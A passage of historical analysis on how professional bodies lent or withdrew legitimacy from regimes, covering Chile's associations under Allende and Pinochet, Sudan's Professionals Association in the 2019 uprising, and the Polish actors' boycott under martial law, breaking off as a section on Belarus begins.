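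Officers who wanted legal cover could find it in more authoritative sources than the professional associations. *Instituciones y poderes del Estado frente a la Unidad Popular* includes a note of October 1972 in which the Supreme Court protested that officials were ignoring court orders. It also includes a resolution of 22 August 1973 by the Chamber of Deputies, whose members, unlike the doctors and engineers, had been elected by the public. The resolution accused the government of systematically breaking the constitution and told the military men in the cabinet that it was their job to put an end to this.

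Urrutia Barraza (2023) argues in *Doctors in Dictatorship* that the Medical Association was an especially damaging opponent because its members were Allende's fellow doctors. Allende seems to have agreed, since he used part of his last radio speech, during the coup, to denounce the professional associations. Within days of the coup, the Medical Association published a statement that praised the junta and urged doctors to help with the "moral and material reconstruction of the country".

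The Bar Association went further and published a report arguing that Allende had become a tyrant and that Chileans had therefore been entitled to rebel. Military leaders made the same argument, adding that a government created by a justified rebellion is legitimate from the start. The association's council noted with satisfaction that the junta's edicts repeated phrases from its own public statements. Writers who defended the coup also cited the strikes. An article in the collection *Chile: The Balanced View* lists doctors and nurses among the people whose protests left the armed forces with "no other alternative".

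This does not show that the associations caused the coup. The truck owners did more economic damage, and the officers had their own reasons. But the associations' declarations let the officers present the coup as a rescue that educated, law-abiding people had requested. The associations then took this message abroad. Their confederation printed more than 15,000 copies of a defence of the junta and had it translated into five languages. Foreign colleagues were harder to persuade, and the head of the French bar refused to receive a Chilean delegation.

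The Bar Association's later conduct gives a reason to doubt its verdict on Allende. It had condemned him for putting himself above the law, but it said little when the junta closed Congress and executed prisoners. When Carmen Hertz reported that soldiers had shot her husband, the lawyer Carlos Berger, the council only asked the justice minister for more information. One councillor told his colleagues how he had handed over to the military a lawyer who worked for a church-backed human rights committee. If a body denounces illegality only on the left, its complaints are as predictable as those of the opposition party in the earlier example and should persuade listeners about as little. Fifty years later, the Colegio de Abogados de Chile's *Declaración Consejo General 1973-2023* (2023) acknowledged a need for self-criticism about the association's role.

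### The decree of 1981

For about two years the junta consulted the professional associations, gave their members government posts and seemed to have restored their old position. From 1975, however, Pinochet relied on free-market economists who saw the associations as cartels. In 1977 the health minister, General Fernando Matthei, told doctors that their complaints about pay and reform were "not negotiable". When the architects asked the next year to see a new land-use policy before it came out, the housing minister told them to get up early and buy the official gazette.

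Decree Law 3621, issued early in 1981, turned the associations into private bodies with voluntary membership. They lost their public powers and could discipline only people who chose to belong. In the associations' own ballots, 92.83% of the doctors who voted, 93.5% of the lawyers and 97.4% of the journalists opposed the change. Julio Durán, the president of the Bar Association, asked how anyone could have imagined that "our own government" would liquidate it. *Colegios profesionales* (1981), published in the pro-government magazine Realidad, credited the associations with resisting Marxism but treated that period as an exception to their usual lethargy.

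The decree also required the new bodies to hold elections. According to the surgeon Juan Luis González, who became president of the Medical Association, the government had appointed the officers of every professional association since the coup. Opposition candidates, many of them Christian Democrats, won these elections. The government had also given up much of its power over the associations, because it could no longer threaten to take away privileges it had already abolished.

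According to Casals, the professions broke with the regime largely because it had shut them out. The dates also fit a charge that a supporter of Pinochet could make, that the doctors took up human rights only after losing control of their fees. But the doctors who led the association after 1981 were mostly different people from those who had praised the coup. Dissidents had been raising the issue of repression for years, and they came to power in the associations because the decree turned the other members against the government.

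### The doctors who examined prisoners

Chilean law required a doctor to examine every detainee on arrival and on release. In secret centres run by the CNI, Pinochet's secret police, some doctors certified that prisoners were in good health after a superficial examination or none. In a speech that Debreu introduces in *Torture, Psychiatric Abuse, and the Ethics of Medicine*, González explained that the certificates made a secret detention look lawful and that interrogators could also use them to judge how much more a prisoner could stand. The doctors usually signed illegibly and the prisoners usually wore blindfolds, so it was hard to find out who had done what.

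Reports of doctors' involvement in torture were already reaching the association from outside. Amnesty International raised the subject with the association's representatives during a visit to Chile, where its delegates examined 19 people, 18 of whom said they had been tortured. In November 1983 the association approved a new code of ethics, which forbids doctors to take part in torture (Chilean Medical Association, 1983, article 25). By then the association's first investigation had begun. The *Informe Comisión Verdad y Memoria* (Colegio Médico de Chile, 2023), the association's own history of these years, describes three proceedings against six doctors.

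| Prisoner | What the association found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| María de los Ángeles Sanhueza, held in secret in March 1982 | A doctor examined her on arrival and departure, which gave indirect support to her mistreatment | One doctor suspended for a year |
| Federico Álvarez, who died after torture in 1979 | Doctors examined him blindfolded, with outsiders present, and did not record his serious injuries | Two expelled, one suspended for six months |
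| Mario Fernández, who died after torture in October 1984 | Two doctors examined him in a secret centre without asking about torture, and one of them asked hospital colleagues to falsify the cause of death | One expelled, one suspended for six months |

In the Sanhueza case, the association heard the victim, the accused doctor and an eyewitness, and obtained medical records that the doctor accepted as genuine. It had no specific rule against torture at the time of the offence, so it relied on the Hippocratic oath and the older code. In the Álvarez case, it compared the doctors' handwriting. One doctor it expelled said he had known the CNI was an intelligence body fighting terrorism and had not wanted to know more.

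González gave higher figures in his speech, saying that the association had investigated 15 doctors and expelled almost all of them. There may well have been 15 investigations, because the 2023 history mentions further inquiries and a list of accused doctors that has since disappeared. But the history records only three expulsions, and González may have been speaking loosely.

The regime had left the association with no power except to say what it thought of its members. Expulsion did not end anyone's career, since doctors no longer needed to belong. Seelman also states in *The position of the Chilean Medical Association with respect to torture* that most doctors involved in torture were members of the armed forces, who did not depend on civilian colleagues for work. Even so, one of the doctors in the Álvarez case wanted to stop the association from judging him. He tried to resign during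 the investigation, and when the association refused, he went to court and argued that it had lost its authority over ethics. The Supreme Court ruled that the association had acted within its own statutes.

### Why the verdicts were hard to dismiss

When an exiled politician accused the government of torture, officials could answer that he wanted power. That answer was weaker against the doctors, because they were harming their own profession's reputation by accusing its members, and they risked reprisals. Police arrested Pedro Castillo, a member of the association's national council, and two other doctors in 1981, and the association's secretary-general missed a 1986 conference on torture because he was under arrest (newspaper report, *Doctors aid torturers*).

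The association was also careful about evidence. González said that charges had to be "beyond challenge", because even a small doubt about a doctor's integrity could ruin a life. The association suspended some doctors and expelled others, according to what each had done. An organisation that wanted only to embarrass Pinochet would have had little reason to be lenient with anyone. The association's caution made it less likely to condemn an innocent doctor, and so made each condemnation more persuasive.

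The verdicts were about medical ethics, but they had political consequences. To convict a doctor of hiding a prisoner's injuries, the association had to establish that the prisoner had been injured. It could therefore show that the CNI tortured people without judging Pinochet's right to rule. The government could not answer by defending the coup or warning about communism, and Chileans who had welcomed the coup could accept the finding without admitting they had been wrong in 1973.

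The association weakened this position in April 1986 when it expelled one of its members, the health minister Winston Chinchón, for making offensive statements about it and ignoring two summonses. Neither complaint involved harm to a patient, so a supporter of the government could reasonably see the expulsion as political and might then be more sceptical of the torture cases.

It is also unclear how many Chileans heard of the verdicts. The association published them in its magazine, *Vida Médica*, and its leaders described the torture cases to a committee of the US Congress in 1984. Those audiences were mainly doctors and foreigners. Experiments in other countries have measured how much people trust doctors, but nobody seems to have measured how these cases affected public opinion in Chile.

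### The Assembly of Civility

In April 1986 professional associations, trade unions and social and community organisations formed the Assembly of Civility, with González as its president. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and architects took part. Its leaders included representatives of women's groups and of Ad Mapu, an indigenous Mapuche organisation, as well as a leader of the truck owners, whose strike had begun the crisis of October 1972. González belonged to the Christian Democrats, but he held his position because the doctors had elected him.

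The assembly set out its members' grievances in the "Demand of Chile", whose title recalls the "Pliego de Chile" of 1972. It also demanded that the people, as the only holders of sovereignty, decide how the crisis should end, appealing to the principle that had made Allende president. To press its demands, the assembly called a national stoppage for 2 and 3 July.

In its *Paro Nacional de Actividades*, the Asamblea de la Civilidad told people to do their shopping in advance, then stay away from work, keep their children at home and buy nothing. At noon they were to sing the national anthem in the main square, without responding to provocation, and at two o'clock they were to return to their own neighbourhoods. At half past eight in the evening they were to turn off the lights, light candles and bang pots, as opponents of Allende had done with empty pots in 1971. Someone too frightened to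 march could still do several of these things at home. Each household would also hear its neighbours banging pots at the same moment, which gave them the common knowledge that Chwe thinks protesters need.

On 3 July the front page of the state newspaper, La Nación (1986), reported that factories, shops and services had worked as usual during the stoppage. The opposition magazine Análisis, in *2 y 3 de Julio* (1986), called it the most significant opposition mobilisation since September 1973. Neither was neutral, and it is hard to know how many people stayed at home. The interior ministry promptly brought charges, which suggests that the government took the stoppage seriously.

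A military patrol seriously burned two young people, Rodrigo Rojas and Carmen Gloria Quintana, on the first day. Witnesses said soldiers had set them on fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chile's changing opposition*. Rojas's mother, a political exile, flew in from the United States under the protection of the US embassy. Rojas died on 6 July. The next day's front page in La Nación (1986) said he had died of serious burns, but did not mention soldiers, and put the number killed during the stoppage at eight. Quintana survived after many operations. One of the doctors who treated her was Jorge Villegas, who had acted as prosecutor in the Medical Association's first torture case.

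La Nación (1986) reported on 8 July that the government had asked for a special judge and accused more people under the State Security Law. González went into hiding. Police arrested him on 11 July with 15 other members of the assembly's board, and he spent more than five weeks in prison before a court released him on bail. A court acquitted him in January 1987. The assembly had meanwhile organised a day of protest for 20 August 1986, with church services in the places where victims had died and a document on justice for the courts.

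When the government jailed a respected surgeon, it gave people another reason to believe that he meant what he said. It also removed the assembly's leaders when they were best placed to follow up the stoppage. Haydée López, a leader in both the Medical Association and the women's movement, told Análisis that strikers in a democracy went back to work once they had won something. This time they had apparently won nothing, she said, but a successful strike under a dictatorship was an achievement in itself.

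### What the professions contributed to Pinochet's defeat

Pinochet stayed in power for more than three years after the stoppage. The associations faced a harder task in 1986 than in 1973, because the army that had answered their appeal against Allende was now the government they opposed. It also remained united. In August the security forces found a large arsenal belonging to a guerrilla group linked to the Communist Party, and in September the group tried to kill Pinochet, who then declared a state of siege. Moderate opponents distanced themselves from the Communists, and the broad alliance that González had represented became hard to sustain.

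The opposition won through a procedure that Pinochet had created. The 1980 constitution required a plebiscite on whether the junta's candidate should govern for another eight years. On 5 October 1988 about 56% of voters rejected Pinochet, and he left the presidency in March 1990. The Medical Association had urged its members to vote No. By then its opposition can't have surprised anyone, and doctors were a tiny part of the electorate.

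The political parties deserve more credit for this victory. They persuaded people who distrusted the regime to register and vote in its plebiscite, ran the campaign, and placed observers at polling stations to make their own count. An association of doctors could not have done that. The parties had been less useful in 1986. The Christian Science Monitor reported that some observers even attributed the stoppage's success to the politicians' low profile, because the public saw them as sectarian and ambitious. The professions could unite people who would not have followed one another's parties, as professionals also did in Sudan three decades later.

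The Catholic Church acted much earlier. Cardinal Raúl Silva Henríquez set up a human rights office, the Vicariate of Solidarity, in January 1976, after the junta had forced an earlier committee of several churches to close. It gave victims legal and medical help and compiled reports of torture while the Medical Association still had officers acceptable to the government. Casals describes the church as virtually the only institution that could work with much independence in those years. When the association began its own investigations, it asked the Vicariate for information about accused doctors. Without those files and the doctors who worked with the Vicariate, the association would probably have had fewer and weaker cases.

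The doctors could judge medical evidence, and the people who had falsified it, better than the parties or the church could. Their judgments made torture harder to deny but did not remove Pinochet. On the night of the plebiscite, the government was slow to publish results. General Matthei, who had told the doctors in 1977 that their demands were not negotiable, by then commanded the air force and sat on the junta. On his way into the presidential palace, he told reporters that the No seemed to have won, which made it hard for Pinochet to claim otherwise.

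## Sudan: the Professionals Association and the fall of Bashir

Sudanese professionals had twice helped end military rule before they turned on President Omar al-Bashir in 2018. In October 1964, when General Ibrahim Abboud ruled Sudan, a student died in clashes with police at the University of Khartoum. An alliance of professional unions led a week of strikes and demonstrations, some lower-ranking soldiers joined in, and the regime collapsed. *Meditating the Revolution* (Guta, 2023) quotes a history that describes activists going round Khartoum's wedding parties one night to find colleagues who would sign a memorandum of protest. In 1985 lawyers, doctors, engineers and university teachers formed a similar alliance against President Jaafar Nimeiri. Their strikes ended on 6 April, when the army removed him.

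Neither alliance kept control for long. According to *Sudan Uprising* (Young, 2020), the 1964 alliance chose a senior civil servant as prime minister, and left-wing professionals filled most of the cabinet. The left then lost the 1965 election badly, and Nimeiri seized power in 1969. In 1985 the generals ran the transition themselves, alongside a civilian cabinet. The elected government that followed lasted until June 1989, when Bashir, an army officer allied with the Islamist movement, overthrew it.

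### Unofficial unions and a study of wages

Bashir's government dissolved the existing unions, replaced them with loyal ones and dismissed thousands of public employees. It also arrested doctors who went on strike. One of them, Ali Fadul, died of skull fractures after 52 days in detention, according to HumAngle's *Sudanese Doctors Diagnosed Their Country And Prescribed A Revolution*. Any praise for Bashir from the loyal unions was therefore weak evidence that professionals supported him. Sudanese professionals who wanted an independent voice had to organise without state recognition, whereas Chile's associations had remained legal under Pinochet.

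In 2012 about 200 professors at the University of Khartoum agreed to form an unofficial union, and other professions followed. Doctors, journalists and lawyers each created a rival to their official body. The three groups drafted the charter of the Sudanese Professionals Association (SPA) in 2016, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Sudanese Professionals Association*, a study based on interviews with members. Some members date the association from 2012, when the groups began to cooperate, but Young dates it from June 2018.

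The charter promised to expose the official unions and defeat them in elections. The founders thought opposition parties had ruined earlier union coalitions by using them for their own purposes, which made the coalitions easy for the security services to discredit. So they planned a year of campaigning on issues that hardly any professional would dispute, and began with pay. They hoped Bashir would fall one day but thought their association far too weak to bring him down.

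In August 2018 the SPA presented a study of the minimum wage at a press conference in Khartoum. Few people attended, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *The Fall of al-Bashir*, and most Sudanese had still not heard of the association four months later. When people began to ask who was organising the protests, the SPA could point to work it had done before the uprising on a problem that every salaried family understood. *The Fall of al-Bashir* attributes part of the SPA's success to this "perceived political innocence".

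### From a wage march to Bashir's removal

On 17 December 2018 the SPA called for a march to parliament on the 25th. Its demands included a minimum wage of 8,664 pounds. Protests over the cost of living had already begun in the provinces. On 19 December, after the price of bread tripled, a crowd in the northern town of Atbara burned down the ruling party's local headquarters. The next day the SPA announced that the march would call for the regime's removal. Thousands set out for the presidential palace with a written demand that Bashir resign, and the security forces violently dispersed them. Facebook shares give a rough measure of how suddenly the SPA became famous. Guta, who analysed 86 of its statements, found that users shared the one of 17 December 14 times and one of 28 December 1,300 times.

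Mohammed Nagi Alassam, a 27-year-old doctor, read the Declaration of Freedom and Change on Facebook Live on 1 January 2019. Representatives of other groups were supposed to appear with him, but the government had arrested some of them the night before. The declaration demanded Bashir's immediate and unconditional departure, followed by four years of transitional government by qualified people. The main opposition alliances signed it, and the signatories became known as the Forces of Freedom and Change (FFC). Security agents arrested Alassam two days later and kept him in prison for 98 days.

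The SPA usually called its large demonstrations for one o'clock on Thursdays. It published the meeting places in advance, so the security forces were often waiting. Protesters mingled with shoppers until exactly one, when a woman would ululate, a traditional expression of joy, and they would all begin to chant. The signal gave a scattered crowd the common knowledge that Chwe describes. The association also gave more cautious people other ways to take part. They could fly a flag or bang utensils outside their homes, and during a strike in March they could stay away from work, go in but not work, or wear a label. Like the pot-banging in Chile, these small gestures showed neighbours that support was growing.

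The SPA called a march to the army's headquarters in Khartoum for 6 April, the anniversary of Nimeiri's fall. It had appealed to soldiers three days earlier in a statement headed "Our Army: There is still hope". Guta cites an estimate of 800,000 marchers. Many of them stayed to hold a sit-in. When security service forces attacked them, a navy captain had a gate opened so that people could take shelter, and about a hundred soldiers came to their defence. At least two soldiers died.

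On 11 April the defence minister, Awad Ibn Auf, announced that the army had arrested Bashir. Young argues that the regime had decayed from within, and that the intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, had been planning for some time to remove Bashir with support from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. This resembles the quarrel among insiders that Przeworski thought decisive. But the crowd also affected the choices of the generals, who feared that their soldiers would refuse to kill protesters on the scale Bashir wanted, and knew that some of the protesters were their own relatives. The SPA had chosen the date and place of the sit-in that made the danger of refusal immediate.

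Ibn Auf intended the army to govern for two years. The SPA called this a coup against the revolution and told people to stay where they were. Ibn Auf resigned after a day, and Gosh, who had hoped to become president, also lost his post. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan took over the military council. His deputy was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemeti, who commanded the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The SPA rejected Burhan too, but on 13 April it named a team to negotiate with the council.

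### Why people trusted a partly anonymous body

Bashir called the SPA a "ghost battalion" because its members were anonymous. Even so, "the SPA represents me" had become a popular slogan by the spring of 2019, according to Africa Is a Country's *The ghost battalion* (2019). This is surprising because listeners cannot judge what an unknown speaker has to lose, whereas Filipinos could see that their bishops were risking their positions.

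The association was only partly anonymous. People knew which professions belonged to it, and the doctors' committee had led a strike at at least 46 hospitals in 2016. Alassam had appeared in public, and his arrest showed that members were in danger. His interrogators wanted to know who else belonged to the SPA and who wrote its statements. They did not learn enough to stop it, because its leaders had prepared a substitute secretariat that took over after the arrests.

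The SPA's followers could also check whether their trust in it was justified. Anyone who answered a call to protest on Thursday could see at one o'clock whether others had come, and after a few successful weeks the next call was easier to believe. A bishop who condemns an election, by contrast, asks people to accept his judgement of facts they cannot see for themselves. When *Africa Is a Country* asked demonstrators in Khartoum in April why they followed the SPA, some praised its clarity and others its power to weaken the regime. A 29-year-old from Darfur said it represented him only in "action, nothing more", because he associated it with the centre of the country.

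Secrecy helped protect members from smears by government agents, who could not easily target people whose names they did not know. The cartoonist Albaih (2019), in *Sudan's emerging online heroes are Bashir's worst nightmare*, wrote that agents ruined popular figures by spreading WhatsApp messages suggesting that these figures were on the government's side. Secrecy also made the association look less partisan than it was. The Arab Reform Initiative found that most of the association's leading members had belonged to political parties, including the Communist, Ba'ath and Umma parties. If the public had known this in December 2018, the SPA might have seemed no more impartial than the parties it had bypassed.

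Anonymity also put members at greater risk if they were detained. Alassam thought he had escaped torture because he was well known, and said the security services tended to abuse detainees nobody had heard of.

### Arrests and killings of doctors

The security services detained more than 150 medical workers between January and April 2019 and tortured many of them. In January, intelligence agents shot and killed a doctor, Babiker Abdelhameed Salama, as he approached them to ask whether he could move injured protesters to a hospital. One doctor told HumAngle that he had stopped carrying his identity card so that agents would not learn his profession.

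That month Bashir accused demonstrators of killing one another with weapons the army did not use, and the claim met a fierce backlash, according to Dabanga's *Sudanese professionals criticise Al Bashir speech* (2019). Doctors were treating the wounded and the SPA's committees were recording deaths and injuries, so its members had better evidence than most of Bashir's critics. The shootings and arrests also made those who kept speaking more believable, as González's imprisonment had in Chile.

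This probably raised the doctors' standing, though no poll measured the change and Sudanese communities had traditionally looked up to doctors anyway. Dabanga's *Sudan uprising* reported that, despite the arrests, medical workers in Khartoum and eight states held vigils on 12 February at the association's call. Strikes, however, can make people less sympathetic to doctors. In 2016 patients and their relatives had blamed striking doctors for neglecting their duties. When the doctors' committee went on strike again in December 2018, for 207 days, it exempted emergencies and intensive care, which made it harder to accuse the strikers of letting people die. Doctors in Myanmar also went on strike after a coup in 2021.

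### How followers recognised real announcements

Sudan's newspapers were censored, so protesters relied on social media, where the government was spreading false stories. In one case the security services tortured students from Darfur until they confessed to planning violence, then released the confessions on Facebook and state television. The BBC's *How fake news from Sudan's regime backfired* describes how the plot failed.

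The SPA's main protection against forgery was its Facebook page, which it had run for years before the uprising. It posted its statements there, along with the place and route of each demonstration and any late changes, so someone who received a doubtful message on WhatsApp could check it against the page. By the end of January the page had more than 240,000 followers, too many for an impostor's new page to match easily. The fixed weekly hour also helped, because a forged call for a different time would have looked odd. Neighbourhood committees passed on the association's schedules, so many people could also check with someone they knew.

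Volunteers checked other material. Activists stated the time, date and place when they posted evidence of violence, so that officials could not dismiss it as old or fake, according to DFRLab's *Sudan’s precarious information environment and the fight for democracy* (2023). Global Voices' *As Sudan transitions to democracy, urgent reforms must tackle disinformation* (2019) describes a website called Karrib, which collected reports of suspected false stories from the public and whose moderators decided which were false. Nobody seems to have studied how many forged SPA notices circulated or how many people they deceived, so it is hard to say how well any of these methods worked.

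False statements could also favour the opposition. In March 2019 a claim appeared on social media that a rebel group led by Abdelaziz al-Hilu had joined the Declaration of Freedom and Change. The group's secretary-general denied it to a newspaper (Sudan Tribune's *SPLM-N al-Hilu denies joining Sudan’s opposition Freedom and Change Declaration* (2019)). The denial was convincing because it came from a named official. An anonymous body has no named official to issue a denial, and if it loses control of its page, it may have no quick way to prove its identity.

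In mid-2020, dissidents within the SPA took over its page around the time of a large demonstration. The association's leaders recovered the page and took legal action. Until the takeover, followers could treat a post on the page as the association's word. Afterward, they had to ask which faction controlled the page, and control did not show which faction had the better claim to speak for Sudan's professionals.

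### Who carried the uprising

A rival account, *Mobilization and Resistance in Sudan's Uprising* (el Gizouli 2020), gives most of the credit to neighbourhood "resistance committees" and poorer Sudanese. It traces the first committees to protests in September 2013, in which the security forces killed about 200 people. By late 2018 Khartoum had about 30 committees. In Kalakla, a crowded district in the south of the city, unemployed graduates, street traders and local gangs already had long experience of police raids. They organised through WhatsApp and had little in common with the committee in the upscale Riyadh district, whose members included graduates of British universities.

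Much of the evidence supports this account. The uprising began in provincial towns, and even the Arab Reform Initiative finds the SPA's role in the first week of the uprising unclear. The association's members came mainly from the independent professions, whereas the alliances of 1964 and 1985 could count on railway workers to paralyse the economy. The professionals' poorly attended press conference suggests that they could not have kept protests going for four months by themselves.

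But the committees also benefited from the SPA. They could bring out their own streets and help neighbouring committees, but they needed a common date for the whole country to act together. Protesters largely kept to the times, places and slogans that the SPA announced, and this made the revolt easier to join. Guta concludes that the SPA amplified what people were already demanding and did not direct them, which fits the change in demands from wages to revolution on 20 December.

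The committees' importance became clearer after 3 June, when forces led by the RSF attacked the sit-in at the army headquarters. The Arab Reform Initiative's study estimates that 108 people died, *Doctors supporting a peaceful uprising* (Hashim, 2019) reports more than 120 deaths, and Young gives a figure of more than 150. The military council shut down the internet, which cut off access to the SPA's page. Organisers went back to leaflets and word of mouth, and on 30 June the committees brought enormous crowds onto the streets.

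### Rejecting one ruler and choosing the next

Four days after the massacre, the SPA asked other countries to recognise it as the only legitimate representative of the Sudanese people (Dabanga's *‘SPA is sole legitimate representative of the Sudanese people’* (2019)). It had helped to deny legitimacy to Bashir and then to Ibn Auf, but its own right to speak for the whole country was much harder to establish.

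People can agree that a ruler must go while disagreeing about what should replace him. Some in the FFC wanted a wholly civilian government, some would share power with the generals to avoid bloodshed, and some wanted an early election. Sadiq al-Mahdi, the leader of the Umma party, was willing under certain conditions to accept the early election that the generals proposed. He pointed out that neither the generals nor the FFC had a mandate from the people.

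The SPA could not easily answer him. Its 1964 and 1985 predecessors had drawn on elected unions, but Bashir's rule had prevented the SPA's member bodies from holding proper elections. The members of its council and secretariat came from central Sudan, although the revolt had begun elsewhere. Few of them were women, although women had been prominent in the protests. None of this had mattered much while the SPA was calling for Bashir to resign, because anyone could agree with that without accepting the SPA as a representative, but it became very important once the association was bargaining over who would govern.

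Burhan cancelled all agreements with the FFC after the massacre, then offered the next day to resume talks. Protests continued, and the United States and the African Union pressured the council's Arab allies. On 17 July the two sides agreed to share power for 39 months. The FFC had given up its demand for an entirely civilian government, partly because it feared more killing. The generals wanted its signature, which suggests that its approval still mattered to them.

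That approval left many protesters dissatisfied. At meetings the committees organised in Khartoum's Burri district, young people shouted down one speaker after another from the SPA and the FFC, and only Alassam could calm them. According to el Gizouli, nobody went to Kalakla to explain the deal. One activist complained to *Africa Is a Country* that the SPA had moved from the street to the side of "political calculation". The SPA also had an interest in praising the deal because it had negotiated it.

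The SPA seems to have understood the problem. In August it announced that it would take no posts in the new government, according to Dabanga's *Professionals Association, Umma Party will not join Sudan govt* (2019). This may have protected its reputation for acting without self-interest, but people still blamed it for the government's mistakes.

### The split, the coup and the war

In December 2019, the transitional authorities dissolved all trade unions by decree, much as Bashir had done thirty years earlier. The Federation of African Journalists' *African journalists strongly condemn dissolution of Sudanese journalists' union* (2019) called this a gross violation of journalists' rights. The old unions had served Bashir, but the SPA's charter had proposed to defeat them in union elections. Free elections would have given Sudan's professionals leaders with a clear mandate.

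The association split over its leadership. In May 2020 its council chose a new secretariat that left out several leading figures of the uprising. The doctors' committee, one of the three founders, accused the SPA of submitting to a partisan bloc. In July, days after the struggle over the Facebook page, the SPA suspended the doctors and four other member bodies. It then withdrew recognition of the FFC's existing structures and allied with al-Hilu's rebels, the group that had denied joining the declaration in 2019. The SPA's office in Gezira, south of Khartoum, rejected the leadership's decisions. It became unclear who could speak for the professionals, and some of the most respected no longer belonged to the association.

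On 25 October 2021 Burhan's army and Hemeti's RSF overthrew the civilian part of the government. *The Sudanese Professionals Association and the Question of Organization and Leadership* (Abushouk, 2024) blames supporters of the old regime and partisan conflict within the FFC for preparing the way. That may be part of the explanation, but the 2019 settlement had also left the coup's leaders in command of their troops. Protesters returned to the streets before Burhan had even made a statement. The army detained Alassam again, this time holding him in solitary confinement for two weeks. In December 2022 more than 40 parties and groups signed a new agreement with the military, which Alassam suspected would only give the generals time to reorganise.

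The army and the RSF went to war with each other on 15 April 2023. Amnesty International (2026) calls the result the world's largest displacement crisis and reports that both sides systematically target activists, journalists and medical workers. Both also run propaganda campaigns that make it hard to tell real information from false, according to Ifri (2026), a French research institute, and few reporters can reach the fighting to check.

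## State broadcasters whose staff refused: Poland 1982 and Belarus 2020

Presenters on state television depend on the government for their studio, audience and pay, whereas doctors and lawyers still have patients and clients after they fall out with it. Nobody therefore expects presenters to criticise the government, and their praise is close to what Greif and Rubin call cheap talk. They are still useful to a ruler because viewers see the same few people every evening for years, reporting the ruler's decrees in the voice they use for football and the weather. If everyone on screen takes the ruler's right to govern for granted, nobody has to argue for it. Each viewer also knows that many others are watching.

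Presenters who never mention politics also lend a regime legitimacy. A culture reporter at Belteleradio, the Belarusian state broadcaster, told Nevedomskaya and Ostapchuk, for *Belarus* (2020), that her name "kind of stood for everything" her employer was doing. If such people refuse to work, the ruler may lose programmes, and the public may learn that people who used to speak for the government no longer will. The ruler can hire others to make the programmes, but it is harder to make the public forget why the old staff left.

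### Uniforms and loyalty interviews in Poland

After General Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981, newsreaders on Polish television's main news programme wore military uniform. Piepiórka, in *Nie tylko Teleranek*, a study of the schedules, explains that the uniforms, army songs and war films were meant to create a solemn mood. The only film on the first evening was about the Second World War battle of Kołobrzeg, where Jaruzelski supposedly fought bravely. The uniforms showed who was in charge, but probably also suggested that the newsreaders were under orders.

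In January 1982 the broadcasting authority began to question its own staff through commissions that included people from the party, the army, the interior ministry and the censor's office. The commissions interviewed about 6,250 of some 9,200 employees and dismissed 513, including 272 journalists, according to Karp (2023), in *Ludowe Wojsko Polskie jako narzędzie medialnej kontroli i propagandy*. One employee remembered waiting in crowded corridors while armed soldiers walked up and down. The commissions asked each person what they thought of martial law, and the managers of the news programme all replied that it had been necessary. Some may have believed it, but viewers could not tell, because people who gave the wrong answer risked losing their jobs.

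In April 1982, five women journalists in an internment camp at Gołdap wrote a letter asking readers, viewers and listeners not to be fooled by what only looked like journalism. They said broadcasters were using professional techniques to pass off falsehood as truth. They addressed the letter to the board of the journalists' association, which the government had already dissolved, so few viewers can have read it at the time.

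### The actors' boycott

Actors could make their refusal visible without a letter. Jan Józef Lipski, a veteran of the opposition, said in an interview recorded in October 1989 that somebody has to tell the public when a journalist is keeping silent, but viewers notice for themselves when a familiar actor disappears, and usually work out the reason (*Actors' boycott*).

Lipski was sure that the boycott began spontaneously. Many actors watched television in the first weeks of martial law and decided that appearing alongside such programmes would be disgusting. They organised themselves only later, around the associations that the government had banned. They kept working in theatres but refused television and radio work. By the end of 1982 most Polish actors had joined, including almost all the famous ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jaruzelski drops the curtain on Polish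 actors' union*.

Many actors kept to the boycott for fear of being called collaborators. Actors who supported it used that word for colleagues who did not, and the culture ministry complained of blackmail. Journalists also denounced actors, sometimes unfairly. Lipski recalled that some rushed to denounce an actor they had seen in a programme several years old, though the actor may have been boycotting television at the time. The resentment could last for decades. Wiszniewski (2012), in *Niektórzy po stanie wojennym mieli pretensje do Ignacego Gogolewskiego*, remembered that colleagues never forgave the actor Ignacy Gogolewski for not siding firmly with the boycott. Gogolewski had argued that words were an actor's only weapon, and that he could change the meaning of a line by moving a comma.

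Actors without television fees depended on ticket sales, so the public's support also mattered. Many could not find other work or qualify for food vouchers, according to *Poland in the 1980s* by Equity, the British actors' union. In an appeal that Encyklopedia Solidarności reprints from an underground weekly, Warsaw actors asked workers to avoid propaganda films and fill the good theatres instead. They said this would support the boycott and count as a vote against the military council. They also told people to avoid certain directors, including Petelski, who had co-directed the film about Kołobrzeg.

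The government first tried persuasion. In July 1982 it allowed the actors' association, ZASP, to resume work, partly hoping that ZASP would call off the boycott. On 18 October the deputy prime minister, Mieczysław Rakowski, warned leading actors that the government was losing patience. Six weeks later the culture ministry took direct control of three Warsaw theatres, dismissed the director of the National Theatre and dissolved ZASP. By then many Poles had doubts about the boycott, and one intellectual told The Christian Science Monitor that the public might have sided with the government if it had waited another month.

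Force did not end the boycott at once. Cardinal Glemp made an early attempt to wind it down by suggesting that watching television was part of a traditional Polish Christmas, which angered some people and which Lipski found hilarious. The boycott gradually dissolved, with the tacit approval of people whose moral judgement actors respected. Lipski thought it faded because people were tired and had suffered for it. Some individuals were still refusing to appear in 1989.

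### What the boycott cost the Polish government

Polish television filled its hours by relying more on films and series from socialist countries. According to Piepiórka, these made up 23% of the films and series shown in November 1981 and 48% between December 1981 and July 1983, while the Western share fell from 50% to 20%. The boycott was only one cause. A Western film cost $3,000 to $5,000 when the country was short of foreign currency, and party officials welcomed more Soviet-bloc films as useful propaganda.

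The share of Polish titles hardly changed, at 27% before martial law and 28% during it, because television could repeat old films and still had a few new series in stock, including *Jan Serce*, a hit in October 1982. Piepiórka finds that the shortage of new Polish series worsened after martial law ended. So when Rakowski was threatening the actors, the government had not yet felt most of the loss of output.

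The refusal probably hurt the regime more that year by being public than by making programmes worse. Jaruzelski wanted Poles to feel that life was returning to normal, but the people they were used to seeing on television were refusing to help. Officials also worried about losing the audience for their propaganda, because viewers found the programmes dull. The two kinds of damage are hard to separate, since a star's absence both spoils a programme and reminds viewers of the refusal. Neither threatened Jaruzelski's hold on power while the army obeyed him.

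### Belarus: the presenters who resigned

Alexander Lukashenko, president of Belarus since 1994, claimed about 80% of the vote in the election of 9 August 2020. Police beat protesters and detained nearly 7,000 people. State television, the main source of news for most Belarusians, played down the violence or blamed the protesters.

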